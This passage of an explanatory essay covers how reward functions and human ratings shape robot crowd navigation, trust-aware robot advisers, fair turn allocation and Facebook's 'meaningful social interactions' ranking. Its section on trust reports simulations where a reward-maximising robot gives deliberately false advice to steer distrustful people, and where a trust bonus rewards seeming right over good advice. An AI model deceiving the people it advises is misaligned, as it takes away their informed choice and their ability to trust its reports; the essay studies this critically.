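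The researchers ran the model on a real robot in an office. In a kind of Turing test, people judged the model's paths to be more human than those from other methods. This supports the model as an imitation of walkers, but people may want a robot to move differently from a person, just as car passengers wanted a gentler driving style than their own. Kretzschmar and colleagues allow for this by letting an operator steer the robot by remote control, so the program can learn from that instead of from walkers.

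The model assumes that people cooperate so that everyone can reach their destination comfortably. Kretzschmar and colleagues found this assumption reasonable in an office but say it would fail in an evacuation, where people put themselves first.

### Learning from comparisons

Wang and colleagues fitted a neural network to people's choices between pairs of clips, as Christiano and colleagues had, so they did not need a list of features. Ten students and professionals in robotics made 1,500 comparisons between clips of about 15 seconds. Because random early behaviour is hard to judge, the researchers first rewarded the robot for trying varied movements, then added 500 demonstrations they made with a keyboard. The raters judged the demonstrations too, so a clumsy one was not treated as a model to follow.

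FAPL is the full method, and APL is a simpler version without the exploration and demonstrations. The table gives results for 500 simulated tests with ten pedestrians each. SARL is a program from Chen and colleagues' paper, and RGL is a later, related program.

| Program | Reward | Average time | Time within 30 cm of someone |
|---|---|---|---|
| CADRL | Written | 34.7 s | 25.8% |
| SARL | Written | 32.5 s | 17.2% |
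| RGL | Written | 27.4 s | 35.4% |
| APL | Learned | 28.7 s | 4.3% |
| FAPL | Learned | 30.1 s | 2.5% |

The learned rewards produced a much better combination of speed and distance, but the comparison favours them. It counts a 25 cm gap as discomfort, while the hand-written reward does not penalise a gap of that size, so training on it did not discourage such gaps. The robot could also see only 90 degrees ahead, which put RGL at a disadvantage because its designers had built it for a full view. Chen and colleagues had reported that SARL spent just 2% of its time too close in tests with a 20 cm limit and pedestrians who reacted to the robot.

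The trial with a real robot matters more because people could say how it felt. Ten participants, averaging 22 years old, walked around a 23 by 16 metre space with a robot running SARL, APL or FAPL, and did not know which program it was using. Those who spent more than two seconds within 60 cm of the robot rated FAPL more comfortable and more natural. The others gave all three programs middling scores for comfort. Participants liked that FAPL moved aside early and rarely stopped suddenly, which a penalty on the robot's current distance from a person does not measure. A trial of ten young adults in an open space is limited evidence of how patients would react in a corridor.

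Researchers still use both approaches. The reward in the 2026 paper with the 45 cm limit is based on fixed zones, while *SPLC* (2026) applies preference learning to crowd navigation.

### How well measurements match people's ratings

Trepella, Martini and colleagues (2025), in *Metrics vs Surveys*, tested the usual hand-made measures against people's opinions. They drove a wheeled robot through eight situations in a laboratory, such as overtaking someone in a corridor or meeting someone at a blind corner. They ran each situation three times with different control settings, for a total of 24 runs. Seventy people watched overhead animations of the runs and rated how unobtrusive, friendly and smooth the robot was and how well it anticipated collisions.

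The measures that best matched the ratings included the average distance to the nearest person, the time the robot spent in the intimate zone, and the time it took to reach its goal. The length of its path had little relation to the ratings, which suggests that onlookers mind delay more than distance travelled. The total amount of turning did not track ratings of smoothness, and no rating clearly followed "social work", a formula that combines the distances, speeds and directions of the robot and the people near it. The team had used that formula as a cost in some of the robot's control software.

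Trepella and colleagues also sorted the runs into two groups, once by the ratings and once by all eleven measures. The two groupings agreed no better than chance, scoring −0.04 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The best selection of five measures raised the score to 0.54, but the researchers had tried 2,047 combinations on the same 24 runs, and some of those would match well by luck.

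Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues produced a score, SN26, by training a neural network to predict the ratings of 4,402 trajectories, most of them simulated. Raters watched each trajectory from above, with a short description of the robot's task, then moved a slider between "extremely bad" and "extremely good". A language model turned each description into numbers for qualities such as urgency and risk, which the network received along with the robot's movements.

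On trajectories held back from training, SN26 had a correlation of 0.80 with the ratings. Some of the hand-made measures did much worse:

| Measure | Correlation with ratings |
|---|---|
| SN26 | 0.80 |
| Most people within 40 cm at once | −0.42 |
| Collisions with people | −0.39 |
| Share of time within 40 cm of someone | −0.32 |
| Cumulative turning | 0.05 |
| Smallest distance to a person | 0.01 |

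The negative figures mean that ratings fell as the measure rose. The figure for the smallest distance improves to 0.40 when the calculation compares only the order of the trajectories. One likely reason is that people care a great deal about a change from 20 to 50 cm but hardly at all about a change from three to four metres.

SN26 still uses fixed distances. Its inputs include whether the robot came within 40, 60 or 80 cm of someone, and removing them raised its average error from 0.160 to 0.191 on the slider's scale of 0 to 1. Removing urgency and the preferred speed raised it only to 0.162. Comfort distances appear to help in judging a trip, though they are a poor measure of it on their own.

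The agreement also depends on whose ratings count. The researchers kept 22 of the 49 participants. They removed people who skipped control questions or contradicted themselves, which is ordinary quality control, but they also removed some whose opinions were far from the average. If the raters had been hospital staff, removing outliers could have excluded a whole ward, such as oncology, because its staff's opinions differed from everyone else's.

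These results do not establish that SN26 works in new places. The researchers drew the test trajectories at random from the same collection as the training data. They kept variants of the same trajectory together, so the network was not tested on near copies of its training data, but they did not hold back a building or a type of task. Every trajectory took place indoors, in an area between 6 and 10 metres across, and the robot's only task was to get somewhere. Of the 182 trajectories recorded with real robots, 109 came from a single room.

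Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues tried the score on three new simulated scenes with four invented tasks. A robot looking for a fire extinguisher during a fire scored close to zero when it moved slowly, and one carrying samples of a deadly virus lost points for moving fast. These scores are sensible, but nobody rated the scenes, so there were no human ratings to check them against. The researchers also left training a robot on SN26 to future work. A robot trained that way would search for the highest-scoring movements, including ones unlike any the 22 raters had judged.

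## Robot advisers: adding trust to the reward

A robot's advice is useful only if someone acts on it, and people are less likely to act on advice from a robot they distrust. Some researchers have therefore added trust to the reward function, as others did with comfort. They have tested the idea in simulations, online games and laboratory experiments, but none of these studies describes a deployed product with a trust term in its reward.

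Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, simulated a robot and a person searching 15 sites in a town for threats. The robot was rewarded only for mission success. Under one assumption about the person, the robot that earned the most reward gave false advice.

### A model of trust

At each site the robot goes in first, estimates the probability of a threat and advises the person whether to wear protective gear. The gear prevents nearly all injury but slows the search. The person has only a rough estimate of the danger from intelligence gathered before the mission. The robot's reward is a weighted sum of two penalties, one for injury and one for time.

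The simulation represents trust as a Beta distribution, a probability curve over values from 0 (no trust) to 1 (full trust). Its shape depends on two running totals, α for good experiences with the robot and β for bad ones. The average level of trust is α/(α + β). Each success adds 10 to α and each failure adds 20 to β, because failures tend to affect trust more than successes do.

The robot succeeds if its advice matches what is at the site, so advice to wear gear succeeds only if there is a threat. Someone who starts with α = 100 and β = 50 has an average trust of 0.67. One success would raise it to 0.69, and one failure would lower it to 0.59. As α and β grow, each new experience changes trust less.

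The simulated person follows the robot's advice with a probability equal to their average trust. Guo and colleagues compared two versions of what the person does when they don't follow it. In the "disuse" version, the person ignores the robot and relies on the rough estimate. In the "reverse psychology" version, the person does the opposite of what the robot advised.

### When false advice scores higher

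The paper gives these costs for each site:

| | With gear | Without gear |
|---|---|---|
| Threat present | injury 1, time 300 | injury 100, time 50 |
| No threat | injury 0, time 250 | injury 0, time 30 |

Suppose health has a weight of 10 and time a weight of 1. (The paper uses other weights.) If the probability of a threat is 0.9, wearing the gear loses 304 points on average and going without it loses 948, so honest advice is to wear it.

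But suppose trust is only 0.2. A person who does the opposite of advice they distrust will wear the gear 20% of the time if the robot recommends it, and 80% of the time if the robot advises against it. The expected costs are

honest advice: 0.2 × 304 + 0.8 × 948 ≈ 819

false advice: 0.8 × 304 + 0.2 × 948 ≈ 433

False advice nearly halves the cost, but it raises the cost for a person who simply ignores the robot. If that person also estimates the danger at 0.9, and wears the gear nine times out of ten when deciding for themselves, the cost is about 356 with honest advice and about 484 with false advice.

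Guo and colleagues found the same difference when the robot planned a whole mission. The robot gave honest advice to a person who ignored advice they distrusted. If the person instead did the opposite of distrusted advice, the robot gave honest advice when trust was above about 0.5 and false advice when it was lower. False advice usually turns out to be wrong, so trust falls further and the person becomes more likely to do the opposite next time. Low trust was therefore as useful to the robot as high trust. Near 0.5, the robot leaned slightly towards false advice, because failures change trust faster than successes and so make the person predictable sooner.

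The paper calls this manipulation, and it worked by the mission's own measure. With an accurate robot, missions that began with trust at 0.33 incurred an average penalty of 768 points, compared with 798 for those that began at 0.67. The person did fare better on that mission, so the robot was not gaming the reward. But few people would agree to be protected by false advice, and the reward had no term for honesty.

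The result depends on a person continuing to listen to a robot they distrust so they can do the opposite of what it advises. Guo and colleagues cite research in which people used reverse psychology on each other, but they did not test whether anyone responds to a robot this way. They also warn that a real person might eventually stop using the robot, and a 15-site mission does not measure that loss.

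### A bonus for gaining trust

To correct the behaviour, the paper adds a term to the reward:

R = R_mission + λ × [trust gained]

The bracket equals 1 if the robot's advice raises trust and 0 otherwise, and λ is its weight. In the illustration, honest advice proves right 90% of the time and false advice 10% of the time, so honest advice earns an extra 0.8λ on average. This must exceed the 386 points that false advice saves, so λ must be greater than about 483.

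The paper's own weights are 1 for health and 0.2 for time, so by the same calculation λ must be about 30. The paper's λ starts at about 30 and shrinks to almost nothing by the fifteenth site, although a robot that plans ahead also counts the bonuses it could earn later. With this reward, the robot gave honest advice in most situations early in the mission, even when trust was slightly below 0.5. At the last site, where the bonus was negligible, it went back to giving false advice.

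Guo and colleagues then ran 10,000 missions under each combination of settings. The table shows results for an accurate robot and a person whose trust started at 0.33. A lower cost is better.

| What the robot expects a distrustful person to do | What the person does | Mission reward only | With trust bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| The opposite | The opposite | cost 768, final trust 0.22 | cost 833, final trust 0.35 |
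| The opposite | Ignores advice | cost 809, final trust 0.22 | cost 763, final trust 0.35 |
| Ignore advice | Ignores advice | cost 711, final trust 0.48 | cost 713, final trust 0.48 |

The trust bonus stopped trust from falling but barely raised it above its starting level. When the robot correctly expected the person to do the opposite of what it advised, the bonus worsened the mission result by 65 points. When the robot expected this but the person just ignored its advice, the bonus improved the result by 46 points. Correcting the robot's expectation, without any bonus, improved the result by 98 points and raised trust further. A designer whose robot gives false advice should therefore check its model of the person before adding a trust term.

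When trust started at 0.67, the bonus made little difference to the cost, which rose from 798 to 801 with a person who did the opposite.

### Rewarding the appearance of being right

The bonus can also make an honest robot worse. If the person trusts the robot completely and the probability of a threat is 0.3, the illustrative weights give an average loss of 268 points with the gear and 336 without it, so the robot should recommend the gear. But there is a 70% chance that the site is empty, in which case the gear will look like a waste of time.

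| Advice at full trust | Expected cost | Chance of proving right |
|---|---|---|
| Wear the gear | 268 | 30% |
| Go without | 336 | 70% |

Advising the person to go without gear earns the robot an extra 0.4λ on average but loses it 68 more points. The robot therefore gives this riskier advice whenever λ is above 170. Making it honest with the distrustful person requires a λ of 483, far above that threshold.

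The trust term rewards the robot for appearing right rather than for giving good advice. These differ when a danger is unlikely but serious, because sensible precautions usually turn out to have been unnecessary, which makes the robot's advice look wrong. Training chatbots on approval ratings carries a similar risk.

The problem is much smaller in the published simulation. With the paper's weights, gear is worth wearing when the probability of a threat is above about 0.47, so good advice is likely to look wrong only between 0.47 and 0.5, where the two choices are almost equally good. The illustration doubles the weight of health relative to time, which widens the range to between 0.23 and 0.5. The bonus can therefore favour bad advice more often when injuries matter more.

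A good adviser can also lose trust it deserves when people judge it by outcomes, even without a trust bonus in its reward. In *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024) simulated a similar mission in which the robot and the person both cared far more about health than time. Trust generally stayed low because the robot chose the advice with the best expected result, while the person judged it by what happened. Where threats were uncommon, the robot seemed overcautious.

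In the study, an unprotected person who meets a threat loses 10 points of health, and deploying the protection takes 10 points of time. If health has a weight of 0.9 and time 0.1, using protection gives a weighted loss of 1 point. Going without it at a site with a 0.3 probability of a threat gives an average loss of 2.7 points. Protection is therefore the better choice, but seven times out of ten the person would have done better without it.

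Deserved trust is the confidence that a robot's actual performance justifies. A person can trust a robot too little, as in this simulation, or too much, and a term that rewards any increase in trust treats both cases alike. An alternative would reward the robot for giving the best advice on the evidence it had, whatever the site turned out to contain. In the illustration, this would give honest advice the higher reward once λ exceeded 386, and it would never favour the riskier advice. But it would reward honesty and encourage trust only indirectly, and it would work only if the robot's estimates of danger were accurate.

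### Limiting what the robot may give up for trust

The 2021 paper gave no general method for choosing λ. In *Reward Shaping for Building Trustworthy Robots in Sequential Human-Robot Interaction*, Guo, Yang and Shi (2023) let the designer set a limit, ε, on how much expected mission reward the robot may give up for trust. Their method then finds a bonus that keeps the loss within that limit.

It uses a form of reward shaping that gives each state a value, Φ, and pays the robot for moving to a state with a higher one:

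bonus = γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Here γ is the discount factor. Summing the discounted bonuses over a mission of N rounds cancels the intermediate values and leaves γᴺΦ(final state) − Φ(first state). The robot can't change the first state, so it can increase its total bonus only by reaching a final state with a higher Φ.

In the paper's version, Φ rises by a fixed amount with every success, and each success adds ε/N to the robot's total score. If the limit ε is 30 points and there are N = 15 sites, each success adds 2 points. A robot that succeeded at every site would gain only 30 points more than one that always failed, so it would never benefit from giving up more than 30 points of mission reward.

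Guo and colleagues tested this in simulation, again with a person who does the opposite of advice they distrust. At the first site the robot estimated the threat at 0.06, so honest advice was to go without gear. With ε set to 0, the robot switched to false advice when trust fell below about 0.5. With ε at 30 it was honest over a wider range of starting trust, and with ε at 300 it was honest in most cases. A limit of 300 is large compared with the total cost of a mission in the 2021 study, which used the same costs and weights and where that total was about 800 before discounting, though the actual loss can be smaller than the limit.

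The robot still succeeds whenever its advice matches what is at the site, so the bonus rewards it for appearing right. The limit caps the damage because it covers lost mission reward from any cause. But it applies to the average over the mission, so the robot could stay within it despite a serious loss at a few dangerous sites.

The paper also describes, but does not test, a bonus for moving trust towards a chosen level instead of always upwards. If designers set that level to match the robot's reliability, the bonus would come closer to rewarding deserved trust. But a robot whose user trusts it too much could then earn the bonus by deliberately giving bad advice.

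### Planning around trust without rewarding it

A robot can take trust into account without being rewarded for it. In *Planning with Trust for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018) built a robot that clears a table while a person watches, and the person can step in to move an object themselves. (This is a different team from the Chen and colleagues who studied robots in crowds.) The reward covers only the objects, but the robot uses trust to predict what the person will do.

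The table held three sealed water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. The last column below follows from the paper's points and shows how confident a person would need to be in the robot before letting it try was worth more than stepping in.

| Object | Robot clears it | Robot drops it | Person steps in | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 1 | 0 | 0 | any |
| Can | 2 | −4 | 0 | above 67% |
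| Glass | 3 | −9 | 0 | above 75% |

A robot that ignored trust went for the glass first because it was worth the most, and people often stopped it. The trust-aware robot started with the bottles, which people were willing to let it take, and took the glass last. It had learned from 76 earlier participants how trust changes and affects people's choices.

Chen and colleagues compared the two robots in an online experiment, where 201 people watched videos, and in a laboratory, where 20 people worked with a real robot. Teams with the trust-aware robot scored significantly higher in both. Online, people stepped in 54% less often for the can and 31% less often for the glass. In the laboratory, nobody stepped in for the can, and people stepped in 71% less often for the glass. Average trust did not differ significantly between the two robots. Teams with the trust-aware robot scored higher mainly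 because it left the risky objects until people had seen it succeed.

The paper also compared the trust-aware robot with one that tried only to maximise trust. The trust-aware robot scored significantly higher in 10,000 simulated runs, which suggests that maximising trust does not maximise team performance. The two strategies behave so similarly on this task that the experiments were too small to distinguish them. Guo and colleagues later described the result as a finding from the human study, which overstates the evidence, because no participant worked with a trust-maximising robot.

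The real robot never dropped anything, so participants' growing trust was deserved, although they did not know that it wouldn't. A robot that was good with bottles but clumsy with glasses could earn the same trust by handling the objects in the same order, and then break the glass. Chen and colleagues suggest that a robot using their method might deliberately fail at something to reduce a user's excessive trust, but they did not test this.

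The robot at the table and the one that gave false advice both plan around trust while maximising a reward for the task alone. At the table, a distrustful person steps in and the team loses points, so the robot does better by earning trust, but in the reverse psychology simulation, a distrustful person is easy to steer with false advice. A reward without a trust term can therefore produce good or bad behaviour, depending on how distrustful people respond.

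*Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (2024) studies a robot that collects objects under a person's supervision and can either try by itself or ask for help. The paper also treats trust as something to infer and team performance as the goal. In experiments with people, the trust-aware strategy outperformed the best strategy that ignored trust. The fitted model also suggests that asking for help with a difficult task can increase trust.

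### Learning what the person cares about

People may also distrust advice because they disagree with the robot about what matters. Someone in a hurry will find a cautious robot annoying even if its estimates of danger are perfect. Bhat, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*, tested whether people trust a robot more when it learns how much weight they give to health and time.

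Fifty-four students at the University of Michigan played a search game on a computer. At each of 40 sites, a program recommended either entering directly or waiting about 15 seconds for an armoured robot to go in as protection. Players who met a gunman without protection lost 5 points of health. After each site, players moved a slider to show how much they trusted the recommendations.

The program inferred a player's weights from their choices, using a form of inverse reinforcement learning. If a player refused protection at a dangerous site, the program lowered its estimate of how much they valued health. It also took the player's trust into account when interpreting their choices. A player who trusts the program at 0.9 will accept at least 90% of its advice whatever their priorities, so each acceptance reveals little about those priorities, and less than a refusal would.

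Every player completed three missions, each with a different version of the program. The table shows average trust on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Version | Started with a good estimate (30 people) | Started without one (24 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes the player shares its weights | 0.73 | 0.42 |
| Learns the player's weights but advises by its own | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| Learns the player's weights and advises by them | 0.72 | 0.65 |

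In the first experiment, the program began with an estimate based on earlier players from the same population. Most people valued health more than time, so this estimate was already close and the program had little to learn. Players said they would be less willing to rely on the version that adapted to them, rating it 3.70 out of 7 compared with 4.34 for the version that assumed shared weights. Bhat, Shi and colleagues suggest that the adaptive version's small adjustments made it seem unpredictable.

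In the second experiment the program had no such starting point, and adopting the player's weights raised trust considerably. Players followed its advice at 35.6 of the 40 sites on average, compared with 28.2 for the version that assumed shared weights, and they were less frustrated. The team's performance, scored by the weights each player had stated beforehand, rose from 45.9 to 51.6, but this increase was not significant and could easily be chance in a group of 24.

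In simulations by Bhat and colleagues, a mismatch in weights mattered most when danger was common. Trust stayed high when threats were rare, even if the robot and person had different priorities. But a cautious person paired with a risk-taking robot had very little trust in the robot by the end of a mission with frequent threats.

The choice between a fixed formula and a personal one therefore depends on how varied the users are. Weights based on other people's choices worked as well as individual ones for these students, who are more alike than the general public.

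But adopting someone's weights is not always in their interest. Bhat, Shi and colleagues give the example of a rehabilitation robot that has to balance a patient's tolerance for pain against their long-term health. If the robot adopted the patient's weights on a bad day, it might gain trust by prescribing too little exercise.

### Fair shares and the weaker player's trust

Trust can also depend on how a system treats people relative to each other. Claure, Chen and colleagues studied this in *Multi-Armed Bandits with Fairness Constraints for Distributing Resources to Human Teammates* (2019), using a two-player version of Tetris. A program decided who would place the next seven pieces, and the players tried to get the highest joint score over 30 turns.

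The program had to learn who was better while the game was going on. It favoured the player with the higher average score, with an allowance for players it had seen less of. Over time, such a program can almost stop giving turns to the weaker player, so the researchers guaranteed each player a minimum share. In pilot tests of this game, a program with no minimum shared out the pieces much as one with a 25% minimum did, so the study compared only these three versions:

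| Minimum share | How the program gives out turns |
|---|---|
| 25% | In every four turns, one each and two for whoever it rates higher |
| 33% | In every three turns, one each and one for whoever it rates higher |
| 50% | The players alternate |

The analysis covered 282 people recruited online. After the game, they rated how much they trusted the program to distribute the pieces well. Weaker players trusted it significantly more with a 33% minimum than with a 25% minimum. They also trusted it more with equal turns than with a 25% minimum, but that difference was not statistically significant.

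Team scores did not differ significantly between fairer and less fair divisions of turns, and the median was highest when turns were equal. The researchers had expected fairer divisions to lower the score, because the weaker player would get more turns. Weaker players scored less per turn when the program gave them fewer turns, perhaps because they stopped trying as hard.

Fairness ratings did not differ significantly between the three versions, although with a 25% minimum, weaker players rated their own share as less fair than stronger players rated theirs. Some participants thought it reasonable to favour the better player in a game about the team's total. One participant wrote that this "makes sense but was why it felt unfair". A designer who measured only perceived fairness would have missed the difference in trust between the versions.

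Claure and colleagues rewarded the program only for the score and required it to give each player a minimum share of turns. If fairness had been a weighted term in the reward, a large enough difference in skill could have outweighed it, and the weaker player might have spent most of a long game watching. The rule prevents that, though the designer still has to choose the minimum. The program also had no incentive to gain trust by seeming fair, because trust was not rewarded. The weaker players trusted it more after it had given them more turns.

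## Facebook's news feed: points for meaningful interaction, and the turn to surveys

Claure and colleagues could ask their players whether they trusted the program that allocated turns. Facebook was a product in daily use, with about two billion users, when it began in January 2018 to order News Feed posts by a formula meant to favour "meaningful social interactions" (MSI). Most of what outsiders know about the formula comes from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, disclosed to US authorities in 2021.

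Adam Mosseri, the head of News Feed, wrote in *Bringing People Closer Together* (2018) that Facebook would predict which posts people might want to discuss with their friends and show those posts higher in the feed. His examples included a friend asking for advice and a news article that prompts a lot of discussion.

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, presented the change as giving up some of the time people spent on the site for the sake of their well-being, since research suggested that contact with friends was better for them than passively watching video. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal article by Hagey and Horwitz based on the documents, reports that staff also had a business reason. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017, and the company feared that users would eventually leave. The formula therefore had to serve both people's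 well-being and their activity on the site, but it measured only activity.

### How the points worked

Facebook gave each kind of interaction a number of points. Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, takes these values for early 2018 from an internal note:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, such as "love" or "angry" | 5 |
| Reshare without added text | 5 |
| RSVP to an event | 15 |
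| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Hagey and Horwitz instead list 5 points for a reply to an invitation and 30 for an RSVP, and the two accounts agree on the rest. Facebook then multiplied the points by a figure for how close the two people were, using 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

The points measured interactions that had already happened, but a feed has to be in order before anyone reacts to it. Lada, Wang and Yan (2021), in *How Does News Feed Predict What You Want to See?*, explain that separate models predict how likely a user is to like a post, comment on it or share it. The system then combines the predictions into one score. In simplified form,

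score = closeness × [1 × P(like) + 5 × P(reaction) + 30 × P(significant comment) + …]

where each P is a predicted probability. The real score also drew on thousands of other signals.

Suppose ten people argue under a post and each writes one long comment. Before any multiplier, the comments are worth 10 × 30 = 300 points, the same as 300 likes. If the people are strangers, the total falls to 90. But a like from a stranger also falls to 0.3 points, so a stranger's comment is still worth 30 likes from strangers.

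A comment counted as significant if it had at least five different tokens (roughly, words), so "You people make me sick" would qualify but "Congratulations!" would not.

The next table compares two posts competing for the top of a feed, using invented probabilities and a multiplier of 1.

| | Holiday photo | Accusation against a politician |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a like | 30% | 5% |
| Chance of an angry reaction | 0% | 4% |
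| Chance of a significant comment | 1% | 5% |
| Score | 0.60 | 1.75 |

The accusation scores almost three times as much as the photo, although far fewer people would like it. Comments account for 1.5 of its 1.75 points and angry reactions for 0.2, so it would still score well above the photo if angry reactions earned no points.

### The surveys behind the weights

Facebook surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. Metz reports that people cared more about who was interacting with them than about the type of interaction, and that Facebook used the answers to adjust the multipliers for closeness.

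Staff also analysed experiments that gave some posts slightly more likes or comments. They used the results to predict how many more posts people would write after receiving extra feedback. This measures activity rather than how meaningful the feedback was, so a comment that provokes someone into posting again counts as much as one that pleases them.

The final weights did not always match the survey answers. Many people placed little value on having their posts reshared, because they saw a reshare as something between the sharer and the sharer's friends. Yet a plain reshare was worth five likes, and a reshare with a few added words could be worth thirty.

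Jenna Burrell of the research organisation Data & Society told Metz that the research seemed quite limited, because the note did not mention asking people about the content of posts or comments. Her objection suggests that the formula measured the wrong thing. People may well value a friend's comment more than a like on average, but any single weight for comments counts a condolence the same as an insult. The distance formulas for robots had a similar fault, since they could not account for whether a delivery robot had arrived at a bad moment.

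In *What Are Meaningful Social Interactions in Today's Media Landscape?*, Litt, Zhao and colleagues asked more than 4,600 people in the United States, India and Japan to describe a recent interaction. The meaningful ones had an emotional, informational or practical effect on people. Facebook gave points for an interaction regardless of its effect.

The team had little more than a month to choose the weights. Facebook says it ran three tests of the score on some of its users before launch, as it normally does.

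### Publishers and parties adapt

Some staff had foreseen trouble. In 2017, before it introduced MSI, Facebook began counting each reaction emoji as five likes. An employee asked whether this would raise the ratio of controversial to agreeable content, according to Nieman Lab (2021).

Mosseri had said Facebook would continue to demote "engagement bait", posts that goad people into commenting. But publishers could get comments without asking for them by choosing subjects people would argue about. In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, emailed a Facebook official about a post titled "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying". It had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race. BuzzFeed had trouble getting its articles on self-care and animals to readers. Peretti said his staff felt pressure to make bad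 content.

In a memo that November, a Facebook researcher reported that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative. The same was true of 13 other popular publishers and sites. The researcher warned that some publishers would choose profit over their audience's well-being.

Political parties described the same incentive. In April 2019, Facebook researchers reported that one Polish party's social media team estimated its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the change. Parties in Spain said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement.

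Publishers and political parties were gaming the score, and the ranking software was working as designed. GT Sophy's engineers could correct the penalties and train new agents. Facebook could change its weights too, but it couldn't control how people wrote their posts, and they would adapt again.

By Facebook's own measures, the change had helped the company. Tests in August 2018 showed that it had slowed the decline in comments and mostly increased the number of people using the site each day. Hagey and Horwitz report that time spent fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but Metz quotes a 2019 research note that lists time looking at the feed among the measures that rose. Staff also found that posts from close connections were more trustworthy and more meaningful to users than those from distant acquaintances. But when Facebook surveyed users repeatedly in summer 2018, many felt that the quality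 of their feeds had declined.

The same weights also had different effects in different countries. In April 2018 Facebook found that relying on MSI was reducing daily use on Android phones in India, and by September it was using a different balance, with more video, in 11 countries. In Myanmar, people took a "haha" reaction to a serious post as an insult, but the reaction earned the same points as "love".

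Among the fixes Facebook's data scientists proposed was a change to "downstream MSI", a part of the score that ranked a post higher if people were likely to comment on it or share it further along a chain of reshares. Early tests showed that reducing this part for political and health posts led to less false content, and Facebook made the change in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, then proposed extending it. In her account of a meeting with Zuckerberg, he was open to testing the extension, but "We wouldn’t launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact".

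Facebook was thus judging repairs to MSI by their effect on the MSI score. If a score rewards angry arguments, removing some of them will lower it, so a real improvement can look like a loss.

### The angry reaction, from five points to zero

In 2019 Facebook's data scientists found that angry reactions were much more frequent on political misinformation, low-quality news, toxic political posts and anti-vaccine content. By then the company had already lowered the value of every reaction once. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, trace the later cuts:

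| Date | Angry reaction | Other reactions |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | 5 |
| 2018 | 4 | 4 |
| 2020, before September | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| September 2020 | 0 | 2 for "love" and "sad" |

In 2019, staff proposed giving different emotions different point values, but Facebook dropped a worldwide version of the plan at the last minute. One employee later attributed this to caution about distinguishing between emotions. Others had argued that anger is a basic human emotion and that protest movements against corrupt governments might need posts that provoke it. Giving every emotion equal points was also a choice, because it treated anger and love as equally good evidence of what people wanted to see.

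In 2020, further research showed that users consistently disliked getting angry reactions to their own posts. A planning document from that July shows that staff chose between weights of 0 and 0.5 for the reaction after asking the communications team which was easier to defend in public.

After the weight reached zero, Facebook's data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, less "disturbing" content and less graphic violence. One document recorded no effect on users' activity. Merrill and Oremus do not report the size of the reductions. Around the same time, Facebook also raised the weights for "love" and "sad" and planned to stop counting single-character comments, so some of the effect may have come from those changes.

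Facebook could halve the score of a post it judged harmful, but this penalty could fail because scores had no upper limit. An average post scored a few hundred points, but in 2019 a data scientist discovered the missing limit and found that a few scores reached a billion. Half a billion would still put a post at the top of the feed. Live video, which Facebook wanted to promote, had a weight of up to 600, and the company capped it at 60 only after the riot at the US Capitol in January 2021.

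### Facebook's replies and the question of cause

Facebook disputed much of this account. In *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong* (2021), its vice-president Nick Clegg accused the newspaper of quoting selectively and denied that the company ignored inconvenient research. He wrote that some ideas involve trade-offs worse than the problem they address. Lars Backstrom, an engineering vice-president, said that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation and that Facebook had a team to limit the damage. A spokeswoman told Metz that MSI was not a "sea change", because earlier versions of the feed had also counted likes, comments and shares.

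Reason (2021), an American magazine, objected that the press had concentrated on anger when "love" had the same weight. In 2020, users clicked "love" 11 billion times a week and "angry" 429 million times. At five points each, love would have contributed 55 billion points and anger about 2 billion. This is a good reply to the claim that anger dominated the whole feed, but not to the 2019 finding, because the feed ranks posts against one another and angry reactions were concentrated on the worst posts.

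The documents are much better evidence of what staff believed and what Facebook chose than of the formula's effect on politics. BuzzFeed had a commercial interest in blaming the algorithm, and the Polish party was estimating its own behaviour. Neither compared people who had the new ranking with similar people who did not. A research firm measured a 43% rise in insults and threats on Spanish political pages over 15 months, but the period began with clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017, before MSI existed. Facebook's spokesman Andy Stone pointed out that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades.

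An experiment by Andrew Guess and colleagues, published in 2023 with Meta's cooperation, provides some of the missing comparison. For three months around the 2020 US election, they gave randomly chosen Facebook users a feed with the newest posts first. Compared with users who kept the standard feed, these users saw less uncivil content but more political content and more from untrustworthy sources, and their political attitudes did not measurably change. The trial began in late September 2020, about when the angry reaction lost its points, so it cannot show what the earlier weights did. It also could not detect a change in what parties published, because that would have reached both groups.

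Trials in 2026 produced further evidence about Meta (formerly Facebook), mostly about addiction and children. Duffy (2026), in *Facebook researchers previously proposed studying whether features were ‘addictive,’ documents show*, reports that in autumn 2018 employees proposed a public audit of features that might encourage compulsive use. Meta never carried it out, but says that other research led to parental controls and safer default settings for teenagers. According to WSOC-TV's *Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg says in deposition that he resisted censoring platforms*, Zuckerberg said in a deposition that time spent had been a major goal until some point in 2017 and that the company had since focused on other measures. His dates fit the switch to MSI. None of this coverage gives new values for the score.

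### Twitter users rate their own feeds

For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025), Smitha Milli, Micah Carroll and colleagues asked people about individual posts, whereas Facebook had asked about kinds of interaction. In February 2023, they recruited 806 Twitter users and collected tweets from each person's algorithmic feed and from a version that showed only tweets from accounts the person followed, newest first. Participants then said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one, what emotions it expressed and how it made them feel.

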